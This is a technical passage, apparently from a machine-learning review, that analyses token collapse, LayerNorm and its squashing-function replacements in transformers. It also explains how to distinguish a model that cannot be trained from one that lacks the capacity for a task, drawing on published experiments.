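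In their experiment on untrained BERT models, adding LayerNorm to attention made the distance between tokens level off well above zero, even with 128 layers. This result is compatible with nearly complete collapse, because the experiment measured raw distance and LayerNorm keeps the vectors long. For 128 tokens of width 768 with unit-variance entries, the distance is about 312 when the tokens are unrelated, and it is still 31 at a token similarity of 0.99 and 3 at 0.9999. The equations of Giorlandino and Goldt, which include LayerNorm, predict nearly complete collapse for near-uniform attention without residual connections.

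### Exact rank and closeness to rank one

Cirrincione claims that LayerNorm is exactly rank-neutral. By his theorem, LayerNorm with a bias of zero preserves the rank of the token matrix. It also preserves the affine rank, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the tokens (1 for a line, 2 for a plane).

Layer normalisation subtracts each row's mean, which lowers a matrix's rank by at most one, and divides each row by a nonzero number, which doesn't change the rank.

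The second part is wrong as stated. The three tokens $(1,-1,0,0)$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,2,-2)$ lie on a straight line and meet all of the theorem's conditions. LayerNorm moves them onto a sphere, and since no line meets a sphere in three points, their affine rank rises from 1 to 2. The conditions, which Cirrincione describes as mild, together exclude every token matrix of full rank, and random embeddings normally form such a matrix.

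Neither part determines whether tokens approach a common direction. In the two-token example, the exact rank is 2 at every layer with or without LayerNorm, but the tokens merge only without it. Wu and colleagues similarly found that in pretrained models, including BERT and GPT-2, the token matrices kept their full rank through all the layers while the range of token directions narrowed.

LayerNorm can therefore leave the rank essentially unchanged while attention with orthogonal value maps collapses and attention with other value maps does not. The 2021 claim that LayerNorm has no effect on convergence does not hold. Cirrincione infers that LayerNorm cannot prevent collapse because it is rank-neutral, and this inference fails for the same reason.

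### Why tokens merge more slowly in pre-norm models

Suppose that attention is uniform over a long sequence and that there are no MLPs. In a pre-norm block, LayerNorm rescales the branch's input, so the overlap between two different tokens entering attention is their cosine similarity $\rho=p/q$. The branch then adds the same average vector, of squared length $\sigma_v^2\rho$ per coordinate, to every token. With a residual strength of 1,

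$$q'=q+\sigma_v^2\rho,\qquad p'=p+\sigma_v^2\rho.$$

The difference $q-p$ never changes, and dividing $p'$ by it gives

$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\rho'}=\left(1+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{q}\right)\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Post-norm follows the same formula, except that LayerNorm resets $q$ to 1 after every branch. In pre-norm, $q$ grows by nearly $\sigma_v^2$ per layer once the tokens are similar. After $\ell$ layers, each new branch adds only about $1/\ell$ of the existing squared length. Since $1-\rho=(q-p)/q$, the remaining difference between tokens shrinks like $1/\ell$ instead of exponentially.

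With $\sigma_v=1$, $q=1$ and a starting similarity of 0.1, the formulas give:

| Attention layers | Similarity, post-norm | Similarity, pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 1 to 17 decimal places | 0.983 |

Pre-norm needs about 96 layers to pass 0.99.

This advantage depends on the embeddings being about as large as the branches' outputs. If $q$ starts at 0.01 instead of 1, the first pre-norm branch raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.92, because LayerNorm enlarges the branch's input but not the residual path. Shrinking the embeddings of a pre-norm model can therefore cause collapse even if attention is unchanged.

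A residual strength above 1 has a much larger effect in pre-norm than in post-norm. In pre-norm, the squared length grows geometrically, so the branches soon add almost nothing. At a strength of 1.5, the similarity in the same calculation never exceeds 0.18, whereas in post-norm it passes 0.99 after 19 layers. The drawback is that the deep layers do very little at first. By layer 20, a branch adds less than a ten-millionth of the squared length already on the residual path.

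Giorlandino and Goldt computed theoretical similarity curves for both placements, with ReLU MLPs included and residual strengths of 1. These curves also show collapse much later with pre-norm. They indicate that MLPs don't reverse the conclusion, but they don't test it independently because they are predictions, not measurements. Their 60-layer BERT had smaller value weights, with $\sigma_v^2=0.2$, for which the attention-only formulas give a final similarity of 0.9998 in post-norm and about 0.90 in pre-norm.

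### Gradients in the two placements

The growing residual path also changes the gradients. LayerNorm divides by the length of its input, so its derivative shrinks as that length grows. A pre-norm model ends with a LayerNorm applied to vectors whose squared length has grown in proportion to the number of layers $L$, so the gradients passed back through it are scaled by about $1/\sqrt L$. This reduction does not occur in a post-norm model, because the input to its last LayerNorm does not grow in length with $L$.

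In *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, Alekseev (2026) credits Xiong and colleagues (2020) with finding that post-norm models had larger gradients in their last layers and that pre-norm models were generally less sensitive to the choice of optimisation settings.

Post-norm gradients can become very small in the lower layers. In the attention-only calculation with $\sigma_v=1$, a change to one token passes along the residual path in full, but the LayerNorm that follows divides its squared size by $1+\rho$. Once the tokens are similar, each layer therefore halves the squared size, and after 12 layers the gradient is 64 times smaller. Kedia and colleagues also found that post-norm gradients can vanish exponentially. In pre-norm, nothing divides the residual path between layers, so the change keeps its full size. A deep post-norm model can thus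 have large gradients at the top and tiny ones at the bottom, which makes it hard to choose a single learning rate.

### What happens when nothing replaces LayerNorm

LayerNorm keeps $q$ at 1 for the vectors entering attention. Attention concentrates on a few tokens when the weight scale exceeds $\beta_c=\sqrt{2/(q(q-p))}$. Without LayerNorm, longer vectors lower this threshold, and doubling every vector's length divides it by four.

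In the attention-only model with no normalisation, residual strength 1 and $\sigma_v=1$, the overlap $p$ doubles in each layer while $q-p$ stays the same. If the similarity starts at 0.1, the threshold $\beta_c$ falls from 1.5 to 0.29 after eight layers. Standard initialisation with 2,048 tokens gives $\beta\approx0.36$, so ordinary query and key weights are now too large. The similarity has risen to 0.97 by then, which would put the threshold at 7.7 in a normalised model. An unnormalised model can therefore have both failures at once. Its tokens point in nearly the same direction but are so long that the small differences between them still produce large differences in attention scores.

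Giorlandino and Goldt conclude from the formula for $\beta_c$ that LayerNorm is crucial for preventing entropy collapse, but they did not test this by training a model without LayerNorm. Other methods can also keep the attention scores small. For example, E-SPA initialises the query weights to zero, and σReparam limits the size of the weight matrices. A model has neither of these protections if LayerNorm is removed before training and nothing else is changed.

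### Replacing LayerNorm with a squashing function

Zhu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh in 2025 as a substitute for LayerNorm, based on the observation that LayerNorm's outputs, plotted against its inputs, often follow an S-shaped curve. Dynamic Tanh applies $\tanh(ah)$ to each entry $h$ of a token's vector, where $a$ is learned, followed by a learned gain and bias as in LayerNorm. Chen and colleagues introduced Derf the same year. It uses the error function $\mathrm{erf}(ah)$, which has a similar S-shaped curve.

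Both functions keep every entry between −1 and 1. With the usual initial gain of 1, the vectors entering attention have $q\le1$, so $\beta_c$ cannot fall below $\sqrt2$. The replacements therefore protect against entropy collapse at initialisation, as LayerNorm does, at least for weights of ordinary size. However, Alekseev's theory suggests that gradients grow too quickly with depth when these replacements are used.

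He measures this growth by the average squared derivative of one layer's token vectors $X^{\ell'}$ with respect to those of an earlier layer $X^\ell$:

$$\mathcal J^{\ell',\ell}=\frac1{Td}\,\mathbb E\left\|\frac{\partial X^{\ell'}}{\partial X^{\ell}}\right\|^2.$$

His theory assumes pre-norm placement, residual strength 1, uniform attention and equal similarity between all pairs of tokens. In its simpler form, attention branches leave $\mathcal J$ unchanged, and each MLP branch multiplies it by

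$$1+\tfrac12\sigma_m^2\,s,$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the combined scale of the MLP's two weight matrices and $s$ is the average squared slope of LayerNorm or its replacement. The squared length $q$ of the vectors on the residual path grows in proportion to the number of blocks $b$ in all these models. The growth of $\mathcal J$ depends on how quickly $s$ falls as a result.

For LayerNorm, $s=1/q$. The factors then look like $1+\zeta/b$, and their product grows as a power of depth, $b^\zeta$, with $\zeta=\sigma_m^2/(\sigma_m^2+2\sigma_v^2)$.

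For tanh or erf, large entries sit on the flat parts of the curve and pass on almost no gradient. Only entries near zero pass on much gradient, and their share falls as $1/\sqrt q$. So $s$ falls only as $1/\sqrt b$. The factors are then roughly $1+k/\sqrt b$ for some constant $k$, and their product grows roughly as $e^{2k\sqrt b}$. This stretched-exponential growth eventually exceeds any power of depth but is slower than exponential growth.

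With $\sigma_m=\sigma_v=1$, increasing the depth from 32 to 128 blocks multiplies the squared derivative by about 1.6 for LayerNorm and roughly 25 for Derf with $a=1$. The constant $k$ is proportional to $a$, so halving $a$ reduces Derf's factor to about 5.

Alekseev compared the theory with measurements in untrained vision transformers. On artificial inputs in which all pairs of tokens had the same similarity, the predictions closely matched the measurements for both LayerNorm and Derf. On CIFAR-100 images, in models with 128 blocks, the predictions for the middle and deep blocks were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values, and often closer. They were less reliable in the early blocks, where real image patches still differ widely in length and similarity. When the attention branches were strong, he needed an extended version of the theory that tracks how derivatives at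 different positions correlate.

### Large gradients without rank collapse

Derf's gradients can grow quickly even though its tokens stay distinct. Alekseev's equations also give the similarity that tokens approach at great depth. For pre-norm LayerNorm with ReLU MLPs, the only solution is 1, which is complete collapse, although the approach is slow. For tanh and erf there is a stable solution below 1, because these functions make similar tokens less alike before they enter a branch. At great depth, a similarity of 0.9 on the residual path becomes

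$$\frac2\pi\arcsin(0.9)\approx0.71$$

at the branch's input. With $\sigma_m=\sigma_v=1$, the tokens settle at a similarity of about 0.90. For $\sigma_m=0.6$ and $\sigma_v=1.2$, one of the settings Alekseev tested, the value is about 0.99, so the protection is weak when attention dominates. Still, replacing LayerNorm in this model keeps the tokens further apart in the long run while making the gradients grow faster. Measuring token similarity alone would make the harder-to-train model look healthier.

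Adam compensates for much of the difference in gradient size between layers, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a large $\mathcal J$ also means that a small change in an early layer causes a large change at the output. Adam gives early and late weights updates of similar size, so the early updates can change the output far more. Smaller learning rates and a longer warmup would limit this effect, but neither would restore differences between tokens that have already merged.

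Alekseev's training experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-100, vision transformers with Derf were more sensitive to depth and initial weight scale than pre-norm models with LayerNorm, especially when $a$ was large. Derf models with smaller $a$ trained stably over a wider range of learning rates, warmup lengths and depths. The experiments cover only the early stages of training on one small dataset. Besides changing the gradients, a smaller $a$ makes each branch's input smaller and closer to a linear function of the residual path, so weaker branches could explain some of the added stability.

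## How can one tell a model that cannot be trained from one that lacks capacity?

A failed run fits both explanations, so a researcher has to run further tests. The researcher must first confirm that the unmodified model learns the task with the same code, data and budget, since otherwise the setup may be at fault. The researcher also needs to know the score expected from chance and the score of any easy partial solution. A sensible order for the tests is to measure the model before training, then vary how it trains, and finally change its initial weights or look for a solution by other means.

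### Measurements before the first step

The researcher passes a batch of real training sequences through the modified and the unmodified model, runs one backward pass, and records three quantities in every layer:

- token cosine similarity $\rho$, with a separate value for the last part of the sequence if the model is causal;
- attention entropy divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens each position can attend to, so that 1 means uniform attention;
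- the gradient norm of each weight matrix, divided by the norm of the matrix itself.

The comparison with the unmodified model matters because transformers that train well also start with nearly uniform attention and unequal gradients. Repeating the measurements with a few random seeds shows which differences between the models are larger than the variation between seeds.

| Reading in the modified model | What to suspect |
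|---|---|
| $\rho$ approaches 1 with depth, and query and key gradients shrink | Rank collapse |
| $\rho$ is low, entropy is near 0, and gradients are large | Entropy collapse |
| $\rho$ looks normal, but gradients differ by orders of magnitude between layers | Badly scaled branches or missing normalisation |
| Everything matches the unmodified model | Poor conditioning, unsuitable training settings or a lack of capacity |

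For a softmax model with residual connections, Giorlandino and Goldt's trainability diagram gives a rough prediction of which reading to expect.

### When token similarity misleads

High similarity at initialisation doesn't always prevent training. The E-SPA models of He et al. trained even though neighbouring tokens in their last layer started out almost identical. Training may separate tokens that start out collapsed, so it helps to measure $\rho$ again over the first few hundred steps. If $\rho$ falls and the loss drops below the lowest value achievable from token frequencies alone, collapse has at most delayed learning.

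The opposite mistake is to blame the initialisation for token collapse found partway through a run. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers between 1 and 16 and output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Token similarity was low at initialisation, rose to about 0.95 early in training while the loss plateaued, and fell again as the model learned the task.

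To find out what caused the plateau, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions by ten from the start of training. Similarity then peaked at about 0.6 and the model learned sooner. Shrinking the same weights prolonged both the collapse and the plateau. In this model, collapse seems to be a symptom of attention weights that training has not yet adjusted. Gopalani and Hu also found that similarity rises early in training in the language models Pythia and OLMo.

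During the plateau, the model had learned to copy the first number. Copying alone gives about 12% accuracy, compared with 6% for the best blind guess. A researcher who stopped the run there might have concluded that the model had the capacity to copy a number but not to add two numbers.

A model can also stay near chance throughout training although its tokens start out distinct, as MixiT did on retrieval.

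### Varying the training run

Each model needs its own search over learning rates, because a rate that suits an ordinary transformer may be far too high for a modified one. A longer warm-up can help if the loss diverges early, but not if the gradients of the query and key weights are zero. If switching optimisers makes the model train, as SOAP largely did for the vision transformer without residual connections, the gradients were useful and the problem is probably poor conditioning.

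Telling the two apart takes more than one run per setting. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) studies a two-layer recurrent network that has to recall the value paired with a key. The network scored 0.021, which is chance level, under ordinary training, and 1.000 with a curriculum based on distance. With denser supervision but no curriculum, one seed in ten reached 1.000. If the true success rate is 10%, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires 29 runs.

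Results at one depth may not hold at another. Collins and colleagues compared recurrent networks on two hard tasks. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) was easiest to train with one layer, but a design called the +RNN was easiest with eight.

Training a shallower version of a model can also show that the full model has enough capacity. Suppose that a two-layer version learns the task and a 16-layer version does not. If the layers have residual connections and trainable output weights, the deep model can reproduce the shallow one by setting the output weights of its 14 extra layers to zero. The deep model must therefore have failed because of a training problem, not a lack of capacity. The argument is weaker without residual connections, because the extra layers would have to pass every token through unchanged, which softmax attention can only approximate.

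Another quick test is whether the model can fit one small batch when trained on it repeatedly. The targets should differ from token to token, because a collapsed model can still learn one label per sequence. Memorising the next token at every position in 32 sequences of 128 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, takes at most about 61,000 bits. In the memorisation test of Dong and colleagues, even MixiT stored about two bits per trainable weight, and at that rate some 30,000 weights would be enough. A model with millions of trainable weights that can't fit such a batch very probably has a training problem or a bug. Fitting the batch does not show that a model has the capacity for the task itself, because it may only have memorised the batch.

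### Changing only the initial weights

The next test is to retrain the failed model with new initial weights, without changing anything else. Mamba is a good example. It is a recurrent alternative to the transformer that compresses all its previous input into a state of fixed size. Earlier work had found Mamba much worse than transformers at copying strings, and had proved that a fixed-size state limits how much any such model can copy.

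Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, suspected that limited capacity was not why Mamba models struggled to copy. Copying 50 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet requires only 235 bits, and the models in their main tests on strings of that length had 24 layers of width 1,024. They changed the initial weights so that the state fades very slowly and the maps that write to it and read from it start out correlated. Within a few hundred training steps, a small four-layer Mamba learned to copy strings up to twice the training length reasonably well. Earlier work had reported tens of thousands of steps.

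The method also multiplies one trainable number by a constant before taking its exponential, but this does not change the range of values the exponential can produce. The default model could therefore represent the same functions, and it failed on these strings because training did not find those functions. The proven limit still applies to strings too long for the state to hold.

### Which repairs settle the question

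Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of functions that the failed model can represent with some setting of its trainable weights, and $\mathcal F'$ the corresponding set for the repaired model. If the repaired model learns the task, $\mathcal F'$ contains a solution. If in addition

$$\mathcal F'\subseteq\mathcal F,$$

the failed model could represent that solution too, so it failed because of trainability. But if the repair adds new functions, the solution may be one of them, and the capacity of the original model remains unknown.

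| Change | Does it add functions? |
|---|---|
| New initial values for trainable weights | No |
| A different optimiser, learning rate or order of training data | No |
| Attention scores multiplied by a positive constant | No, if $W_Q$ or $W_K$ is trainable |
| A different positive residual strength | No, if the branches' output weights are trainable and a normalisation layer follows |
| A restored residual connection | Yes, in general |
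| The uniform part subtracted from attention | Yes, in general |

The constants that scale the residual path and the branch do not change the model's capacity, because trainable weights can absorb them. In a post-norm block, only the ratio of the two paths matters, so dividing the branch's output weights by $\alpha$ has the same effect as multiplying the residual path by $\alpha$. The weights can also absorb the constants in a pre-norm model with a final LayerNorm, though later branches must absorb higher powers of $\alpha$. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain the failure of Giorlandino and Goldt's 60-layer BERT with residual strength 1.

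Restoring a residual connection can change which functions a model can compute. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, proved that an MLP with ReLU units and a residual connection almost never computes a function that the same MLP could compute without one. In the simplest case, with one input $x$ and one hidden unit, the MLP computes $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$, which is zero on one side of the origin. Adding $x$ makes the function nonzero on both sides unless $w_1w_2=-1$, so one hidden unit can't produce it without the residual connection. Two hidden units can, because $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

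The difference in capacity may therefore be small, but an ordinary transformer's success still doesn't prove that the version without residual connections can represent a solution.

Subtracting the uniform part from attention has the same effect as adding a second head with uniform attention and negated value weights. An ordinary model with twice as many heads could therefore represent everything a model with this subtraction can, but one with the same number of heads generally can't.

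### When some weights are frozen

Freezing a weight matrix does not always reduce capacity. In a single head as wide as the model, the attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$. Karbevski and Mijoski point out that $W_Q$ can then be fixed to the identity, because $W_K$ alone can produce any value of the product. The same is true of any invertible $W_Q$, whatever its scale.

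They also trained GPT-style models with several heads and normalisation, which their theorems do not fully cover. With $W_Q$ fixed at the identity and the attention scores rescaled, a 117-million-parameter model matched an ordinary one with 124 million. The modified model benefited from higher learning rates, which is another reason to give each model its own learning-rate search.

The scale of a frozen weight matters when no trainable weight can compensate for it. In Zhong and Andreas's random transformer of width 16, for example, attention scores cannot go much above 0.1. Multiplying the frozen query and key maps by ten each would raise the possible scores to around 10, enough for one token to receive most of the attention. If the model then learned retrieval, the new scale might have given it a capacity it previously lacked.

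If the gain of the preceding LayerNorm were trainable, it could raise the scores by the same amount, and the value weights could shrink to compensate. Rescaling the frozen maps would then not allow the model to represent any new functions. Before rescaling a frozen weight, a researcher should therefore check whether a trainable weight could undo the change.

### Proving that no solution exists

If repeated repairs fail, a lack of capacity becomes more plausible, but the failures can't prove it because each training run ends at only one setting of the weights. Proving it requires an expressivity argument, which shows that no setting can work.

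*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) distinguishes what a model can express from what gradient descent can find, and addresses the first. The parity task is to determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The paper argues that to solve it, state space models, the family that includes Mamba, need state updates that depend on the input and can have negative or complex eigenvalues.

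A simple case shows why the sign matters. Suppose that the model stores one number $h$, and that reading a one changes it to

$$h\mapsto ah+b,\qquad a>0.$$

On a long run of ones, $h$ either stays constant or moves in one direction, toward a limit or without bound, while the correct answer alternates at every step. A fixed ReLU MLP that reads $h$ cannot keep alternating, because its output converges as $h$ approaches a limit and is linear in $h$ far from zero. With $a=-1$ and $b=0$, $h$ changes sign at every input of 1, which solves the task if the model can also leave $h$ unchanged at every input of 0.

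This argument rules out every setting of $a>0$ and $b$, which no number of training runs could do. But it applies to sequences of unlimited length, and the same model may well have a solution for sequences of up to 20 tokens. An expressivity argument explains a failed run only if it covers the model size and sequence lengths used in that run.

### Finding a solution by other means

A researcher can prove that a model has enough capacity by choosing its weights by hand. In the adding task of Gopalani and Hu, position vectors can make each output after the first attend equally to the two numbers it has to add. If the embeddings store each number in a coordinate of its own, attention delivers the average of the two, and doubling it gives their sum $s$. Leaving out normalisation, an MLP can then use two ReLU units to compute

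$$r=s-17\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(s-16)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-17)\right],$$

which is $s$ modulo 17. The bracket is 0 for sums up to 16 and 1 for larger ones. If the output map gives each candidate answer $v$ the score $2rv-v^2$, the highest score goes to $v=r$.

Weights from a successful run can help locate what is slowing training. Gopalani and Hu copied the embeddings and the query and key weights from a trained model, froze them, and retrained the layers that followed. The loss plateau largely disappeared. Copying the trained MLP, or the embeddings without the attention weights, made little difference, so the plateau came mainly from the time needed to learn the attention pattern.

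Nobody can write a language model's weights by hand, but a researcher can start from a trained model and change its architecture gradually. If the final model performs well, it has the capacity, even if it could never have learned from random weights.

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the division by each token's standard deviation in GPT-2 Small's LayerNorms with division by a constant, which leaves only a linear map. Doing this to all the LayerNorms at once ruined the model, and further training never brought its loss back below 20. He then replaced the LayerNorms one at a time, starting with those before the MLPs, and trained for a few steps after each replacement. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 but recovered.

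The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took two hours on one GPU. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the best model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of fine-tuning. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850, respectively. Heimersheim estimates that a difference of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

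The sudden and gradual removals started from the same trained model and led to the same architecture. The sudden removal therefore failed because the model could not be trained.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a penalty that keeps the token vectors at similar lengths, and compared the results with models that kept LayerNorm and had equally long fine-tuning. The losses on OpenWebText were:

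| Model | With LayerNorm | Without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The increase in loss from removing LayerNorm did not grow steadily with model size. The one serious exception was GPT-2 XL on The Pile. Without LayerNorm, its mean loss was 130, although its median was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. Very few sequences caused the high mean, and Baroni and colleagues think the model was extremely overconfident on them.

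Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues infer that LayerNorm gives a small, lasting benefit. They may be right, but longer fine-tuning is only one way to search for better weights, so its failure to close the gap doesn't prove that the models without LayerNorm have less capacity.

Gradual removal can also begin during the original training. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replaced each normalisation layer with

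$$g\,\frac{h}{r(h)}D_\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,h\,D_{\tilde\gamma},$$

where $h$ is a token's vector, $r(h)$ is its root-mean-square size, $c$ is a fixed constant, and $D_\gamma$ and $D_{\tilde\gamma}$ contain trainable gains. The gate $g$ stays at 1 while the learning rate warms up and then falls smoothly to 0, which leaves a linear map.

Eight-layer models with 1 to 30 million parameters were trained on TinyStories from random weights. Removing every normalisation layer except the last raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing all of them raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one outlying run. The models without any normalisation needed a penalty to control the length of the last token vectors, because once the correct token has the highest score, such a model can lower its loss just by making those vectors longer. The same effect may have contributed to GPT-2 XL's overconfidence.

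All these models had normalisation early in training, when their weights were still close to random. Their success shows that good solutions without normalisation exist, but not that training without it from an ordinary initialisation would find them. Baroni and colleagues expect that training without normalisation from the start will work only for small language models.

### Three published failures

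The same reasoning gives a different verdict in each of three cases from earlier sections:

| Failed model | What the successful model changed | Added functions? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer vision transformer without residual connections | Initial weights, optimiser or both | No | Trainability |
| MixiT on retrieval | Fixed mixing replaced by attention that responds to the input | Yes | Capacity unknown |
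| Random transformer with 8 or 16 layers on addition | Different attention, plus trained MLPs and value maps | Yes | Capacity unknown |

The vision transformer is the clearest example. With AdamW, Ji and colleagues raised its accuracy to 78.1% by changing only the initial weights, so the original model had enough capacity to reach at least that score.

Dong and colleagues' expressivity argument for MixiT leaves out the trained MLPs, so it doesn't settle whether the model could solve retrieval. A useful test would be to start from a trained Frozen-QK model, which solves retrieval, and slowly blend its attention matrix into a fixed one while the other weights adapt. If the final model still solved retrieval, that would show fixed mixing has the capacity, but a failure wouldn't show that it lacks it.

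The random transformer solved addition with two layers but not with eight or 16. The argument from depth does not apply, because the extra layers are frozen. Rescaling those layers could change the model's capacity, but the embeddings are trainable, so a researcher could start them at a larger scale instead. In a pre-norm model, this would keep the tokens more distinct without expanding the set of functions the model can represent. The scale must not be so large that the frozen layers have almost no effect. If the 16-layer model then learned addition, it would have failed earlier because it was hard to train, not because it lacked capacity.
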